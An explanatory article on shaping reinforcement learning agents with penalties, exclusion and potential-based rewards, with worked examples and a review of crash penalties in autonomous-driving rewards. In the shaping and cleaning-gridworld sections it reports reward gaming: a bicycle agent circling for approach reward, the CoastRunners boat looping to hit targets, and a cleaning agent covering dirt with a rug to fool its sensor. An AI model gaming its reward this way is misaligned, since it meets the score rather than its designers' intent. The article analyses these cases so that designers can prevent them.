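# Steering reinforcement learning agents by excluding or penalising outcomes in training

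## How a success criterion steers a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trying it many times. A scoring rule gives each try a number, and a training procedure adjusts the agent so that later tries tend to score higher. Engineers use the method to train robot controllers and game-playing programs, and more recently language models that answer questions and write software.

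The scoring rule designers choose rarely captures everything they care about. A rule that rewards a simulated driver for arriving early also indirectly rewards running red lights. When an agent learns such a shortcut in training, designers can change the rule to give the unwanted outcome no reward, penalise it, or limit how often it may occur. These changes sometimes remove the behaviour with little loss of performance, but they can also have no effect or make the agent stop attempting the task. The arithmetic that determines which of these happens can be done by hand.

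### Attempts, rewards and updates

An attempt is one complete run at the task, such as one drive or one answer to a question. The success criterion is the rule that scores what the agent did in an attempt, and training aims to increase this score. The agent may receive the score in parts during the attempt. Each part is a reward, and their total is the return. The policy is the agent's learned way of choosing actions. In each situation, it assigns a probability to every available action, so the same policy can produce both a good attempt and a bad one at the same task.

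Training depends on that variation. Each cycle runs the policy, scores the attempts, and adjusts the numbers inside the policy so that the actions in well-rewarded attempts become more probable. A return of 8 is good if the policy's usual return is 3 but poor if it is 9. Most training procedures therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the usual return, from each attempt's return and reinforce the attempt according to the difference.

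Group-relative training takes its baseline from other attempts at the same task. The method comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), in which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained a language model on mathematics with 64 attempts per question. To calculate an attempt's advantage, the method subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Training then makes the attempt's actions more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

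Suppose four attempts at a maths problem earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The advantages in every group add up to zero. As *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, raising one attempt's advantage therefore lowers the others.

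Now suppose all four attempts fail. Every reward equals the average of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the policy does not change. The same happens if all four attempts succeed, or if all four receive a reward of 7, because the procedure learns only from differences in reward within the group.

Groups in which every attempt earns the same reward are common. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) call such groups silent. They proved that, for rewards of 1 and 0, the standard deviation of a group's rewards sets the strength of the update. With k correct attempts out of G, it equals √(k(G − k))/G, which for four attempts gives 0.43 for one success, 0.5 for two, and 0 for none or four. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, its group is silent with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, so a problem solved one time in twenty gives a silent group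 of eight about 66% of the time. Across the 215,608 problems of the Big-Math dataset, they put the share of silent groups of eight at 44%. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards silent groups and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of groups with mixed rewards.

### Ways to constrain success

Designers have several tools for keeping an outcome out of an agent's behaviour. A penalty subtracts a fixed amount, the penalty weight λ, from the reward when the unwanted outcome occurs. Exclusion gives an attempt no credit if it contains the outcome, whatever else it achieved. A permitted rate is a limit that the designer sets directly on how often the outcome may occur. Blocking takes the unwanted action away from the agent or overrides it before it has an effect. Ending the attempt when the outcome occurs makes the agent forfeit any reward it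 could still have earned.

Training with several rewards can use a method similar to exclusion. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a conditioned reward, which is zero unless another, more important reward has reached a threshold. They use it because weights alone often failed. When one objective was much easier than another, language models tended to improve on the easy one almost regardless of the weights. In maths training that rewarded both accuracy and brevity, conditioning gave better results on the objective they had ranked first than a larger weight did.

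### A worked example

In an example task, an agent can break a rule and earn 10, take a compliant route and earn 8, or do nothing and earn 0. The table gives the return of each course of action under different success criteria.

| Success criterion | Break the rule | Comply | Do nothing | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 10 | 8 | 0 | Break the rule |
| Penalty of 1 | 9 | 8 | 0 | Break the rule |
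| Penalty of 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 | Break the rule or comply |
| Penalty of 3 | 7 | 8 | 0 | Comply |
| Exclusion | 0 | 8 | 0 | Comply |
| Penalty of 3, no task reward | −3 | 0 | 0 | Comply or do nothing |

A penalty of 1 lowers the violation's return from 10 to 9, which is still more than the compliant route's 8, so the agent's best choice doesn't change. At a penalty of 2, the two routes tie. This is the break-even penalty, the weight at which the unwanted behaviour and its best alternative earn the same expected return. Any penalty above 2 makes compliance the best choice. The agent then stops breaking the rule and never incurs the penalty, so the designer loses only the difference in task performance, 10 − 8 = 2. This loss, called the score cost, is the same for every penalty above 2.

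In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this for deterministic systems in which any state that makes failure unavoidable leads to it within a bounded time. They showed that some finite penalty makes every optimal controller avoid failure wherever failure is avoidable, and that larger penalties do not change the optimum. A penalty is a poor tool for a designer who would accept, say, one violation in ten attempts, and a permitted violation rate works better. In the example, the best policy always breaks the rule when the penalty is below break-even and never breaks it when the penalty is above, while at break-even every mixture of the two earns the same.

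Exclusion produces compliance without anyone having to find the break-even penalty. It acts like a penalty equal to whatever the violating attempt would have earned, here 10. It does not discourage violations on a task where no compliant route succeeds, because breaking the rule and doing nothing both earn 0. In group-relative training, all attempts at that task get the same reward, so they provide no learning signal. An agent that already breaks the rule there will keep doing so unless what it learns on other tasks carries over.

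A penalty does distinguish violation from inaction on such a task, but it may wrongly favour violation. With a weight of 3, the violation still earns 7 against 0 for doing nothing, so the best policy complies where it can and breaks the rule otherwise. The penalty must exceed 10 before the best policy leaves the impossible task alone. A designer who cares about both kinds of task therefore has to clear two break-even penalties, 2 for tasks where compliance is possible and 10 for tasks where it is not.

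The last row of the table removes the task reward and keeps the penalty, so no behaviour scores higher than doing nothing. In practice the agent tends to end up doing nothing, because attempts to comply sometimes go wrong. If one attempt in ten does, trying scores −0.3 on average, while doing nothing scores 0. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained a 30-billion-parameter language model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. One version of the training penalised steps that produced an error and gave no reward for a finished proof. The success rate fell to roughly zero in all three runs.

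They call this the inaction trap, and a task reward does not always prevent it. If the task is so hard that every attempt in a group fails, the attempts differ only in their penalties, so the penalty alone directs the update.

### Why the threshold moves

In real tasks, breaking the rule seldom gains the agent the same 2 points every time. Suppose it gains 0.5 points in a quarter of situations, 1.5 in another quarter, 3 in another and 6 in the rest. A penalty of 1 then removes a quarter of the violations, a penalty of 2 removes half, and only a penalty above 6 removes them all. In each situation the agent stops breaking the rule once the penalty exceeds the gain, so the overall violation rate falls in steps as the penalty rises. With thousands of different situations, the steps can be so small that the decline looks gradual, even if the agent responds exactly as the arithmetic predicts.

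Chance moves the threshold as well. Imagine that the fast route earns 10 and causes a crash in one attempt out of ten, while the slow route earns 8 and never crashes. The expected cost of the penalty is now only λ/10, and break-even rises from 2 to 20. In general, if two policies earn A and B on the task and produce the unwanted outcome with probabilities a and b, they tie at

λ = (A − B) / (a − b).

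Exclusion is too weak in this case. It cancels the reward for one fast attempt in ten, which leaves the fast route with an average reward of 9, compared with 8 for the slow route. The best policy therefore still takes the risk.

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) derived a worst-case version of this ratio, intended to hold whatever the task rewards are. The numerator is the largest difference in reward per step, multiplied by the longest expected length of an attempt. The denominator is what they call controllability, which measures how much a change of policy alters the chance of ending safely. In their example, an agent starts one step from an unsafe state and two steps from the goal, with a penalty of 1 per step. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is also only 1, the best policy is to walk into it, because that ends the attempt sooner. Once that penalty exceeds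 2, the best policy is to walk to the goal. When moves go astray at random with probability p, controllability falls to 1 − 2p, and the penalty that guarantees safety grows without limit as p approaches one half.

A delayed penalty also has less effect, because training procedures commonly discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor such as 0.9 for every step that passes. A penalty that arrives 20 steps after the violation then counts for about 12% of its original size, so deterring a gain of 2 takes a penalty of roughly 16.5. The general formula from Massiani and colleagues has the same exponential dependence on delay, so the penalty can become extremely large if failure takes much longer to arrive than the agent's effective horizon. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) sets its penalty by a similar comparison between the return from an action that leads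 to an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps and the least that an agent could earn by staying safe forever. Bounds like these cover the worst case, so they will often be larger than a particular task needs.

### What is optimal and what training finds

A break-even penalty describes the best policy under a criterion, but training may not reach that policy. Training makes small changes to the current policy, and those changes depend on which attempts happen to be in the same group.

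In the 10/8/0 task with a penalty of 3, many attempts early in training achieve nothing. A group of four might contain one violation, one compliant success and two failures, with rewards of 7, 8, 0 and 0. The average is 3.75, well below the violation's reward, so the update makes violations more probable even though the penalty exceeds break-even. A reward of 7 will fall below the average only when failures have become rare. With a penalty of 30, the rewards are −20, 8, 0 and 0, and the average is −3. The two failures are now above average, so training reinforces them along with the compliant success. Under exclusion, the rewards are 0, 8, 0 and 0, and training reinforces only the compliant success. On this narrow point, exclusion looks better than a penalty, provided that the group contains a compliant success.

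Dividing by the spread can cancel the effect of a larger penalty. Three violations and one compliant success receive rewards of 7, 7, 7 and 8 under a penalty of 3, and −20, −20, −20 and 8 under a penalty of 30. The advantages are identical in both cases, at −0.58 for each violation and +1.73 for the compliant attempt. Liu and colleagues demonstrated the same effect with pairs of attempts, where rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same update as rewards of 0 and 2. Some later methods, including the one used to train the model DeepSeek-V3.2, leave out the division, which preserves the size of the gap between rewards. But when Liu and colleagues left it out while training a model to call software tools, the model failed to learn the required output format.

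Very large penalties also have a practical drawback that the theory of optimal policies does not cover. Massiani and colleagues warn that they can lead to poor exploration, where the agent tries too few actions to discover what works. Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the penalty from 0 to 5 in a grid world with a patch of lava, where reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, each step reduced the reward by 0.1, and a quarter of moves were random. Small penalties produced policies that ended in the lava, while large ones kept the agent out of it but lengthened training.

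The hardest case is an agent that never tries the compliant route. If all four attempts in a group break the rule, they score 10 each with no penalty, 7 each with a penalty of 3 and −290 each with a penalty of 300. In each case the four scores are equal, so the group provides no learning signal. If the policy complies once in a hundred attempts, about 4% of groups of four include a compliant attempt, as do about 47% of groups of 64.

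Finding one example may not be enough either, because many training procedures limit how far a single update can move a probability. *DAPO* shows that under the usual limit of 20%, an action's probability can rise from 0.01 only to 0.012, while an action already at 0.9 is effectively unrestricted. *DAPO* therefore raises the upper limit to 28%.

Li and Shi built a task to show how completely this obstacle can block learning. Before writing to a protected file, the agent had to read an access-control file and request permission. If it skipped either step, the write reported success but did nothing. Before training, the agent never read the access-control file, even with the rule in its prompt. Every method that relied on reward alone finished with zero success, including one that gave extra reward for the missing step, because no attempt ever included that step. A single scripted demonstration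 then raised success on unseen versions of the task to 100%. Designers can check whether an agent faces this obstacle by sampling a few attempts from the starting policy and looking for the behaviour they intend to reward.

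## Extra rewards that change the goal: the bicycle and the boat race

When an agent never finds the behaviour its designers want, they can reward it for getting closer, a practice called reward shaping. A robot that earns reward only at its destination may wander for thousands of attempts and learn nothing, while a small reward for every step in the right direction gives it feedback from the start. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the agent as training on the task reward plus the extra reward, but designers still judge it on the task reward alone. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) found reward shaping in 13 of the 19 papers it reviewed. However, the extra reward can change which policy is best.

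### Two agents that went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a target. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the target but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting reward on the part of each lap that led towards the target and losing none on the way back.

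Klassen (2016) quotes their account in lecture slides on reward shaping and simplifies the problem to a short row of positions with a goal at one end. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a move forward gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so moving forward and then back gives a total of 1. With no time limit and no discounting, an agent that moves back and forth for long enough collects more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

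In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe the best-known case of circling, an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. Although the boat kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than it could have earned by completing the course normally.

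In a blog post on such failures, DeepMind (2020) calls the boat's targets a shaping reward, while OpenAI describes them as the game's own score. The difference affects what a designer can do. If finishing has its own reward and the targets are only hints, the designer can give hints in a way that keeps finishing the best policy. But circling is already the best policy if the targets are the whole score, and adding hints in that way won't change this.

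### The shaping theorem

According to Bahrpeyma, the bicycle's failure motivated the central theorem on reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer first gives every state, meaning every situation the agent can be in, a number called its potential, Φ. A natural choice in navigation is minus the distance to the goal, so that the potential rises as the agent approaches. Each move from one state to the next then earns an extra reward of

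F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(state),

where γ is the discount factor for one step of delay. The theorem is that adding F leaves the set of best policies unchanged.

The bicycle's reward lacked a penalty for moving away from the goal. If an agent starts ten steps from the goal, takes two steps towards it and then two steps back, the formula with no discounting (γ = 1) gives +1 for each step towards the goal and −1 for each step away, for a total of zero.

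| Step | Distance to goal | Reward for approach only | Reward for approach, charge for retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 9 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 9 to 8 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | 8 to 9 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 9 to 10 | 0 | −1 |
| Whole lap | | 2 | 0 |

Suppose reaching the goal is worth 50 and an attempt lasts at most 200 steps. Under the approach-only reward, riding straight to the goal earns 50 + 10 = 60, while circling for the whole attempt earns 100. If the reward also penalises moving away from the goal, circling earns nothing and riding straight to the goal still earns 60.

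The proof needs only addition. Over an attempt of three steps, through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The two terms in Φ(s₂) cancel in the same way, and what remains is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). For an attempt of N steps, every potential between the first and the last disappears, leaving

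γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because it depends only on where the attempt started. If the designer also sets the potential to 0 wherever an attempt ends, the other term is 0. Every path from the same start then receives the same total extra reward, −Φ(s₀). Adding the same amount to every policy's expected return doesn't change how the policies rank. In attempts that never end, the γᴺ term shrinks towards zero, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

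The cancellation happens on each path separately, so it holds even when chance affects the agent's moves. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, point out that it also holds for agents that see only part of their surroundings. The potential does not have to be accurate either, because a bad estimate of progress may waste training time but cannot change which policies are best. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this when it takes potentials from models that interpret images and text.

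Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If extra reward does not have this form, there can be tasks in which it makes a worse policy optimal, so no one can call it safe without knowing more about the task. Many improvised bonuses probably leave the best policy unchanged, but the designer has to check. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes this point about reward rules written by language models. A bonus on every step can make it worthwhile for the agent to delay the end of an attempt. Giving a bonus only once prevents the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but may still change which of two routes is better. For example, if one route earns 8 and another earns 6, a single bonus of 3 on the second makes it the better one.

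### What the guarantee requires

The potential must be 0 at the end of an attempt, and this is the easiest condition to get wrong. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.9, entering the first state brings 100 + 9 = 109 and entering the second brings 900, before subtracting the potential of the previous state, which is the same for both. Shaping has therefore made the ending with no reward the better one. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the extra reward on the final move to zero instead, but this does not work, because the same imbalance can occur one state earlier.

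The rule also applies when an attempt runs out of time, whatever state the agent is in, because the attempt has ended. The same state can keep its usual potential in attempts that pass through it and continue. Khabibullaev and Dandekar left the potential in place at their limit of 324 steps and accepted a small error, because discounting had by then reduced the potential to about 4% of its size.

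Klassen lists further conditions for training without discounting. There must be a final state that the agent cannot leave and where it receives no further reward, every policy must eventually reach that state, and its potential must be 0. With discounting, the formula must use the same γ as training. If a designer gives flat rewards of +1 and penalties of −1 while training discounts by a factor of 0.9 per step, the lap in the table is worth 1 + 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729 = 0.361, because the penalties come later than the rewards.

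The original theorem also assumes that the potential stays fixed during training. Devlin and Kudenko extended it in 2012 to potentials that change over time. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that Behboudian and colleagues found a flaw in another extension, a method of converting other rewards into potential form, which could change the best policy. Their alternative shrinks the extra reward during training until it has no influence by the end.

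### What shaping does to learning

Safe shaping cannot change the best policy, so its value lies in how quickly training finds that policy. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent that learns by estimating the return of each action makes exactly the same updates whether it receives the extra rewards or starts with the potentials added to its estimates. Shaping therefore acts like a first guess about which states are promising. The ideal guess would be the return that the best policy earns from each state, which would leave the agent little to learn.

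Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested how much the form of the reward matters. Their agents had to cross a small grid through the single gap in a wall or in a line of lava, with a task reward of at most 1 for reaching the goal. In 20 runs, the agents received a bonus for getting closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away, the same omission as in the bicycle experiment nearly thirty years earlier. None of them learned the task, and in testing they went round in loops, as the bicycle had, in almost every attempt. Attempts that timed out collected 11.0 to 11.5 in bonuses, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 when the potential formula was applied to the same distances.

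The potential formula did not always help, though. On the lava grid, agents without shaping reached the goal in 76% of final tests. A potential based on straight-line distance gave 61% and had no detectable effect on learning speed, since the straight line often leads into the obstacle. A potential based on the shortest open path gave 93% and faster learning. But when agents had to cross the walled grid with a narrower view, 3 of the 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, while every run without shaping succeeded in learning. The researchers suspected a small reward that the formula gives on every step spent far from the goal. When they reversed its sign by shifting the potential, 2 of 10 runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

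### Why a constraint cannot take this form

The proof also shows that safe shaping cannot stop an agent from breaking a rule if breaking it is already the best policy. In the earlier example, the returns were 10 for breaking the rule, 8 for complying and 0 for doing nothing. If the starting state has a potential of −4, shaping without discounting adds 4 to each return, giving 14, 12 and 4. Breaking the rule is still the best policy, as it would be under any other potential.

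Writing the penalty into the potential doesn't help either. Suppose the start has a potential of 0 and every state after a violation has a potential of −3. The agent loses 3 when it breaks the rule, but the potential must return to 0 when the attempt ends, so the agent gets the 3 back on the last move and the returns are again 10, 8 and 0. If the designer leaves the potential at −3 at the end, the penalty remains and the returns become 7, 8 and 0. This changes the best policy because it breaks the condition that kept shaping from changing it.

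Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava grid shows how an agent can recover a penalty. In one set of runs, they lowered the potential of every cell next to lava as a warning. An agent lost reward on entering such a cell and got it back on leaving, even if it left by stepping into the lava. During the first 500,000 training steps, 56% of attempts ended in lava, compared with 53% for the same straight-line potential without the warning and 23% with no shaping. Setting the potential to 0 at the end of an attempt had made matters worse early in training. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava raised the potential to 0 and brought an immediate extra reward of about 0.5, while the best step forward brought about 0.12. The extra rewards even out over a whole attempt, so stepping into lava is never the best policy, but an agent early in training also responds to the immediate reward. The evidence comes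 from two small tasks with ten runs per setting, and the comparison of early deaths was exploratory.

A constraint meant to change behaviour therefore has to alter the ranking of policies, so the designer cannot use the theorem to justify it. The designer has to show instead that the outcome is bad enough to justify giving up task reward to avoid it, and that the highest-ranked policy is one they want. Adding up the rewards around any loop the agent can repeat is an easy check, and it would have exposed the flaw in the bicycle's reward before training began.

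*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) combined shaping with a penalty. A cleaning agent earned 1 whenever a sensor stopped detecting a piece of dirt, whether the agent picked it up or threw a rug over it. Potential-based shaping guided the agent towards dirt and then towards the bin. With shaping alone, the trained agent covered two of the four pieces and delivered none. Osei then subtracted 2 for each piece covered, and 2 if the agent was still carrying dirt when the attempt ended. Leaving the shaping aside, covering a piece now earned 1 − 2 = −1, ignoring it earned 0, and delivering it earned 1. The new agent covered nothing and delivered two pieces, but was still carrying a third when time ran out.

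The penalty was probably not enough by itself. The second agent also trained for 800 attempts instead of 500, on one fixed layout, and demonstrations of honest delivery made up half of each training batch. In an earlier version, newer experience gradually overwrote those demonstrations in the agent's memory, and the number of deliveries fell back towards that of the agent without a penalty.

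## Crash penalties in autonomous driving

In the cleaning task, a penalty of 2 was clearly large enough, because covering a piece of dirt gained only 1. The right size is harder to judge for a car crash. Every trip carries some risk of crashing, so the penalty determines how many successful trips make up for one crash. In their 2021 review, Knox and colleagues calculated this number for published driving rewards and found it extremely low.

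### Crashing or staying parked

Their 19 papers included every one they could find on reinforcement learning for driving at the leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus several from respected venues on autonomous driving. They chose ten for close study and asked the researchers for missing details, since only one paper fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an attempt. A collision appeared impossible in one of the ten tasks, which left nine rewards to test.

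For each reward, Knox and colleagues estimated the return of a trip in which the car reaches its destination, one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway, and one in which it never leaves its parking place. When a paper did not give the route length, they usually assumed 1 km.

Presumably everyone would rather leave a car parked than send it on a drive that is certain to end in a crash, so the parked car should have the higher return. In seven of the nine rewards, the crash has the higher return. The original reward for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for a collision that does complete damage. A car that crashes halfway along a 1 km route earns about 501 points, while a parked car earns 0. Another reward subtracts 100 points for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian, but a car travelling at 60 km/h earns 60 points every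 tenth of a second, so it recovers the loss in less than 0.2 seconds. A third penalises a parked car so heavily for missing its target speed that its return is −3,711, compared with +175 for the crash.

One of the seven rewards came from a racing video game and had no crash penalty. Knox and colleagues note that real-world safety standards should not apply to it. Excluding this reward, the count is six out of eight.

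### The indifference point

A reward can rank a parked car above a certain crash and still make a very dangerous car worth driving. To measure this, Knox and colleagues looked for the crash rate at which driving and staying parked are worth the same. If a trip succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash, the two are equal when

G(parked) = pG(success) + (1 − p)G(crash),

where G is the return. Subtracting G(crash) from both sides gives

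G(parked) − G(crash) = p[G(success) − G(crash)],

and therefore

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)].

This value of p is the indifference point. A car must succeed more often than this to earn more by driving than by staying parked.

Suppose a successful trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −90. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected return when the probability of a successful trip is p = 90/100 = 0.9, because nine successful trips earn the 90 points that one crash loses. The break-even formula for risky routes gives the same answer.

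To express the result as a distance, note that the car completes p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash and covers half the route on the trip that ends in one. This gives

kilometres per collision = [p/(1 − p) + 0.5] × route length.

With p = 0.9 and a route of 1 km, the car drives 9.5 km per collision.

A designer can also start from an acceptable crash rate and work back to the penalty. If the limit is one crash in 100,000 trips, the other 99,999 trips earn 10 points each, or 999,990 in total. The crash penalty must then be 999,990 to offset them, assuming that the car earns nothing on the trip that ends in a crash. A penalty of 90 is about 11,000 times too small for this limit, even though it is nine times the reward for a completed trip.

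Only two of the nine rewards ranked parking above crashing, so only they had a meaningful indifference point. The reward for LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds, was the stricter of the two. It subtracted 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision, where v is the speed in metres per second. At the system's average speed of about 1.35 metres per second, the penalty was roughly 2,300 points. The indifference point was 0.9617, or about 25 successful trips per crash. Each trip covered only 40 metres, so driving scored better than parking for any car that averaged more than 1.02 km per collision. For the other reward, which came from a study of crossing junctions, the threshold was 0.11 km.

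Knox and colleagues compared these distances with police-reported crashes among American drivers. As a very low standard, they took the crash rate of 16- to 17-year-olds and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of the added risk when a driver is legally drunk. A driver at this standard would have a collision roughly every 2,000 km. Under all nine rewards, a car could crash more often than that and still be worth driving. Even LeTS-Drive's reward allowed 2,000 times as many crashes, and it would have needed a penalty of more than 4 million points to match the standard. The distances depend on rough assumptions about routes and speeds, but no plausible change to those assumptions would close a gap this large.

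### Why a large penalty can stop a car from driving

Designers have a reason to keep crash penalties low. A large penalty can push an agent that drives poorly into the inaction trap, where it stays parked and gets no practice. The table shows the largest penalty at which driving is worth at least as much as staying parked, if a successful trip earns 10 and staying parked earns 0.

| Trips that succeed | Largest crash penalty at which driving pays |
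|---|---|
| 50% | 10 |
| 90% | 90 |
| 99% | 990 |
| 99.999% | 999,990 |

Under the penalty in the last row, an agent early in training that crashes on every second trip would lose almost 500,000 points per trip on average, so staying parked is its best choice until it drives better.

Later experiments show the same danger. Two of the comparison systems in *DriveMind* (2025) trained with a penalty for collisions and no reward for progress, and at least one of them settled on speeds close to zero. Another comparison system earned a reward for smooth driving, but large safety penalties often made it too cautious. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) warns that crash penalties can make an agent's estimates of its future return too pessimistic, and recommends giving enough positive reward early in training to offset the penalties.

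Knox and colleagues accept that the problem is real but do not think it justifies a permanently low penalty. Designers can begin with a policy that already drives reasonably well. They can also start with a small crash weight and raise it as the driver improves, moving down the rows of the table until the weight reaches its true value. Unlike potential-based shaping, a reduced penalty changes which policy is best while it lasts, but by the end the agent trains on the reward the designer wants.

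This only works if the designer knows the true value. One suggestion from the review is to measure every consequence of driving in money. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million. If a trip is worth $10 to its passenger, one fatal crash cancels out the value of 1.16 million trips, so a penalty of 999,990 against a reward of 10 is not excessive for a fatal crash.

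### How designers chose the weights

The researchers behind eight of the papers told Knox and colleagues that they had chosen the weights by trial and error. They wrote down a weighted sum of terms, trained an agent, and adjusted the weights or the terms until the agent drove satisfactorily.

This probably helps to explain the low penalties. A designer who sees a car refusing to move can fix it quickly by lowering the crash penalty to suit the agent's current skill. That penalty becomes too lenient once the agent drives better, but the agent's behaviour may not prompt the designer to raise it.

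Knox and colleagues add that a reward tuned in this way may fit only the conditions under which it was tuned. They suspect that designers often train the final agent for longer than the agents they used to choose the reward weights. Comparisons between training methods also become unfair, because the reward suits the method used during tuning. They consider trial and error appropriate for tuning shaping rewards, provided that these remain separate from the measure of success, and for correcting that measure after an agent's behaviour reveals something about the task that the designer had overlooked.

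### Crash costs in 2025 and 2026

Since the review, designers have changed how they introduce a crash penalty more than how large they finally make it. Some now raise the penalty during training, much as Knox and colleagues proposed. In *MILER*, Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues (2026) used a simple simulator to train a policy for driving on rough terrain. They started with light penalties for collisions, unsafe speeds and jerky driving, and raised them steadily over the first 2% of training so that the agent would not settle on standing still. The policy then drove two real vehicles for a total of 17.3 km on a test track without human intervention, at speeds of up to 33.6 km/h. The drives tested the whole system, so they do not show how much the gradual increase contributed.

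Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, also increase the penalties for collisions and for hitting the road edge as training proceeds, while gradually reducing the reward for progress. In most collisions they penalise only the car at fault, usually the one behind, which they found important for stable training.

In *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), a collision at any point in a 3.2-second stretch of driving replaces the whole return for that stretch with −5, so the car also loses the reward for its progress. This combines exclusion with a penalty. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the common practice of subtracting the same hand-picked amount for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. *How to Brake?* (2025) makes the penalty proportional to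 the square of the relative speed, while LeTS-Drive (2019) used the square of the car's own speed.

The final penalties often remain small. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) gives 100 points for completing a route. A collision ends the attempt and deducts 1 point, so a car that crashes halfway earns 49, while one that never moves earns 0. This reward fails the same comparison as the seven rewards in the review. *CaRL* keeps the penalty small so that an agent early in training does not lose points for starting to drive.

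*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives the driving agent 25 points for arriving and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) give each simulated car a random crash weight between 0 and 1, which the policy observes, so one policy learns a range of driving styles from reckless to cautious. They set the weight to its maximum for testing. A car receives a reward of 0.25 for each of up to eight waypoints, and a collision subtracts the weight multiplied by 1 + 0.1v, where v is the speed in metres per second. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses a similar scheme with weights from 0 to 3 and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

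The next table gives the indifference point for each of these four rewards. The calculation includes only the main terms. Where a penalty depends on weight or speed, it uses the highest weight and a speed of 10 metres per second.

| Reward | Success | Parked | Crash | Share of trips that can end in a crash before parking is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeger and colleagues | 100 | 0 | 49 | All of them |
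| Sisask and colleagues | 2 | 0 | −1 | 67% |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning*, hitting a pedestrian | 25 | 0 | −15 | 63% |
| *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* | 1 | 0 | −4 | 20% |

A limit of one crash in 100,000 trips would be 0.001% in the last column. The calculation covers only the reward, and a system may also limit risk in other ways.

### What a low penalty does to the trained car

A car trained with a lenient reward can still crash rarely. In tests on CARLA, Jaeger and colleagues' policy hit other vehicles about 85% less often than Roach, an earlier system with a more complicated reward. Sisask and colleagues took most of their reward terms from Gigaflow, whose developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. With the terms and weights in the table, driving would earn more reward than staying parked even if the car crashed once every 0.4 km.

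The indifference point compares driving with not driving, but a trained agent usually has the better option of driving more carefully. For example, a careful policy might crash once in 1,000 trips and a hasty one once in ten, with both otherwise completing the route. Under the 100-point reward, even with a crash penalty of only 1, the careful policy averages 99.9 and the hasty one 94.9, mainly because a crash forfeits the reward for the rest of the route. If the car loses little progress by driving carefully, a small penalty can be enough to make careful driving the better policy.

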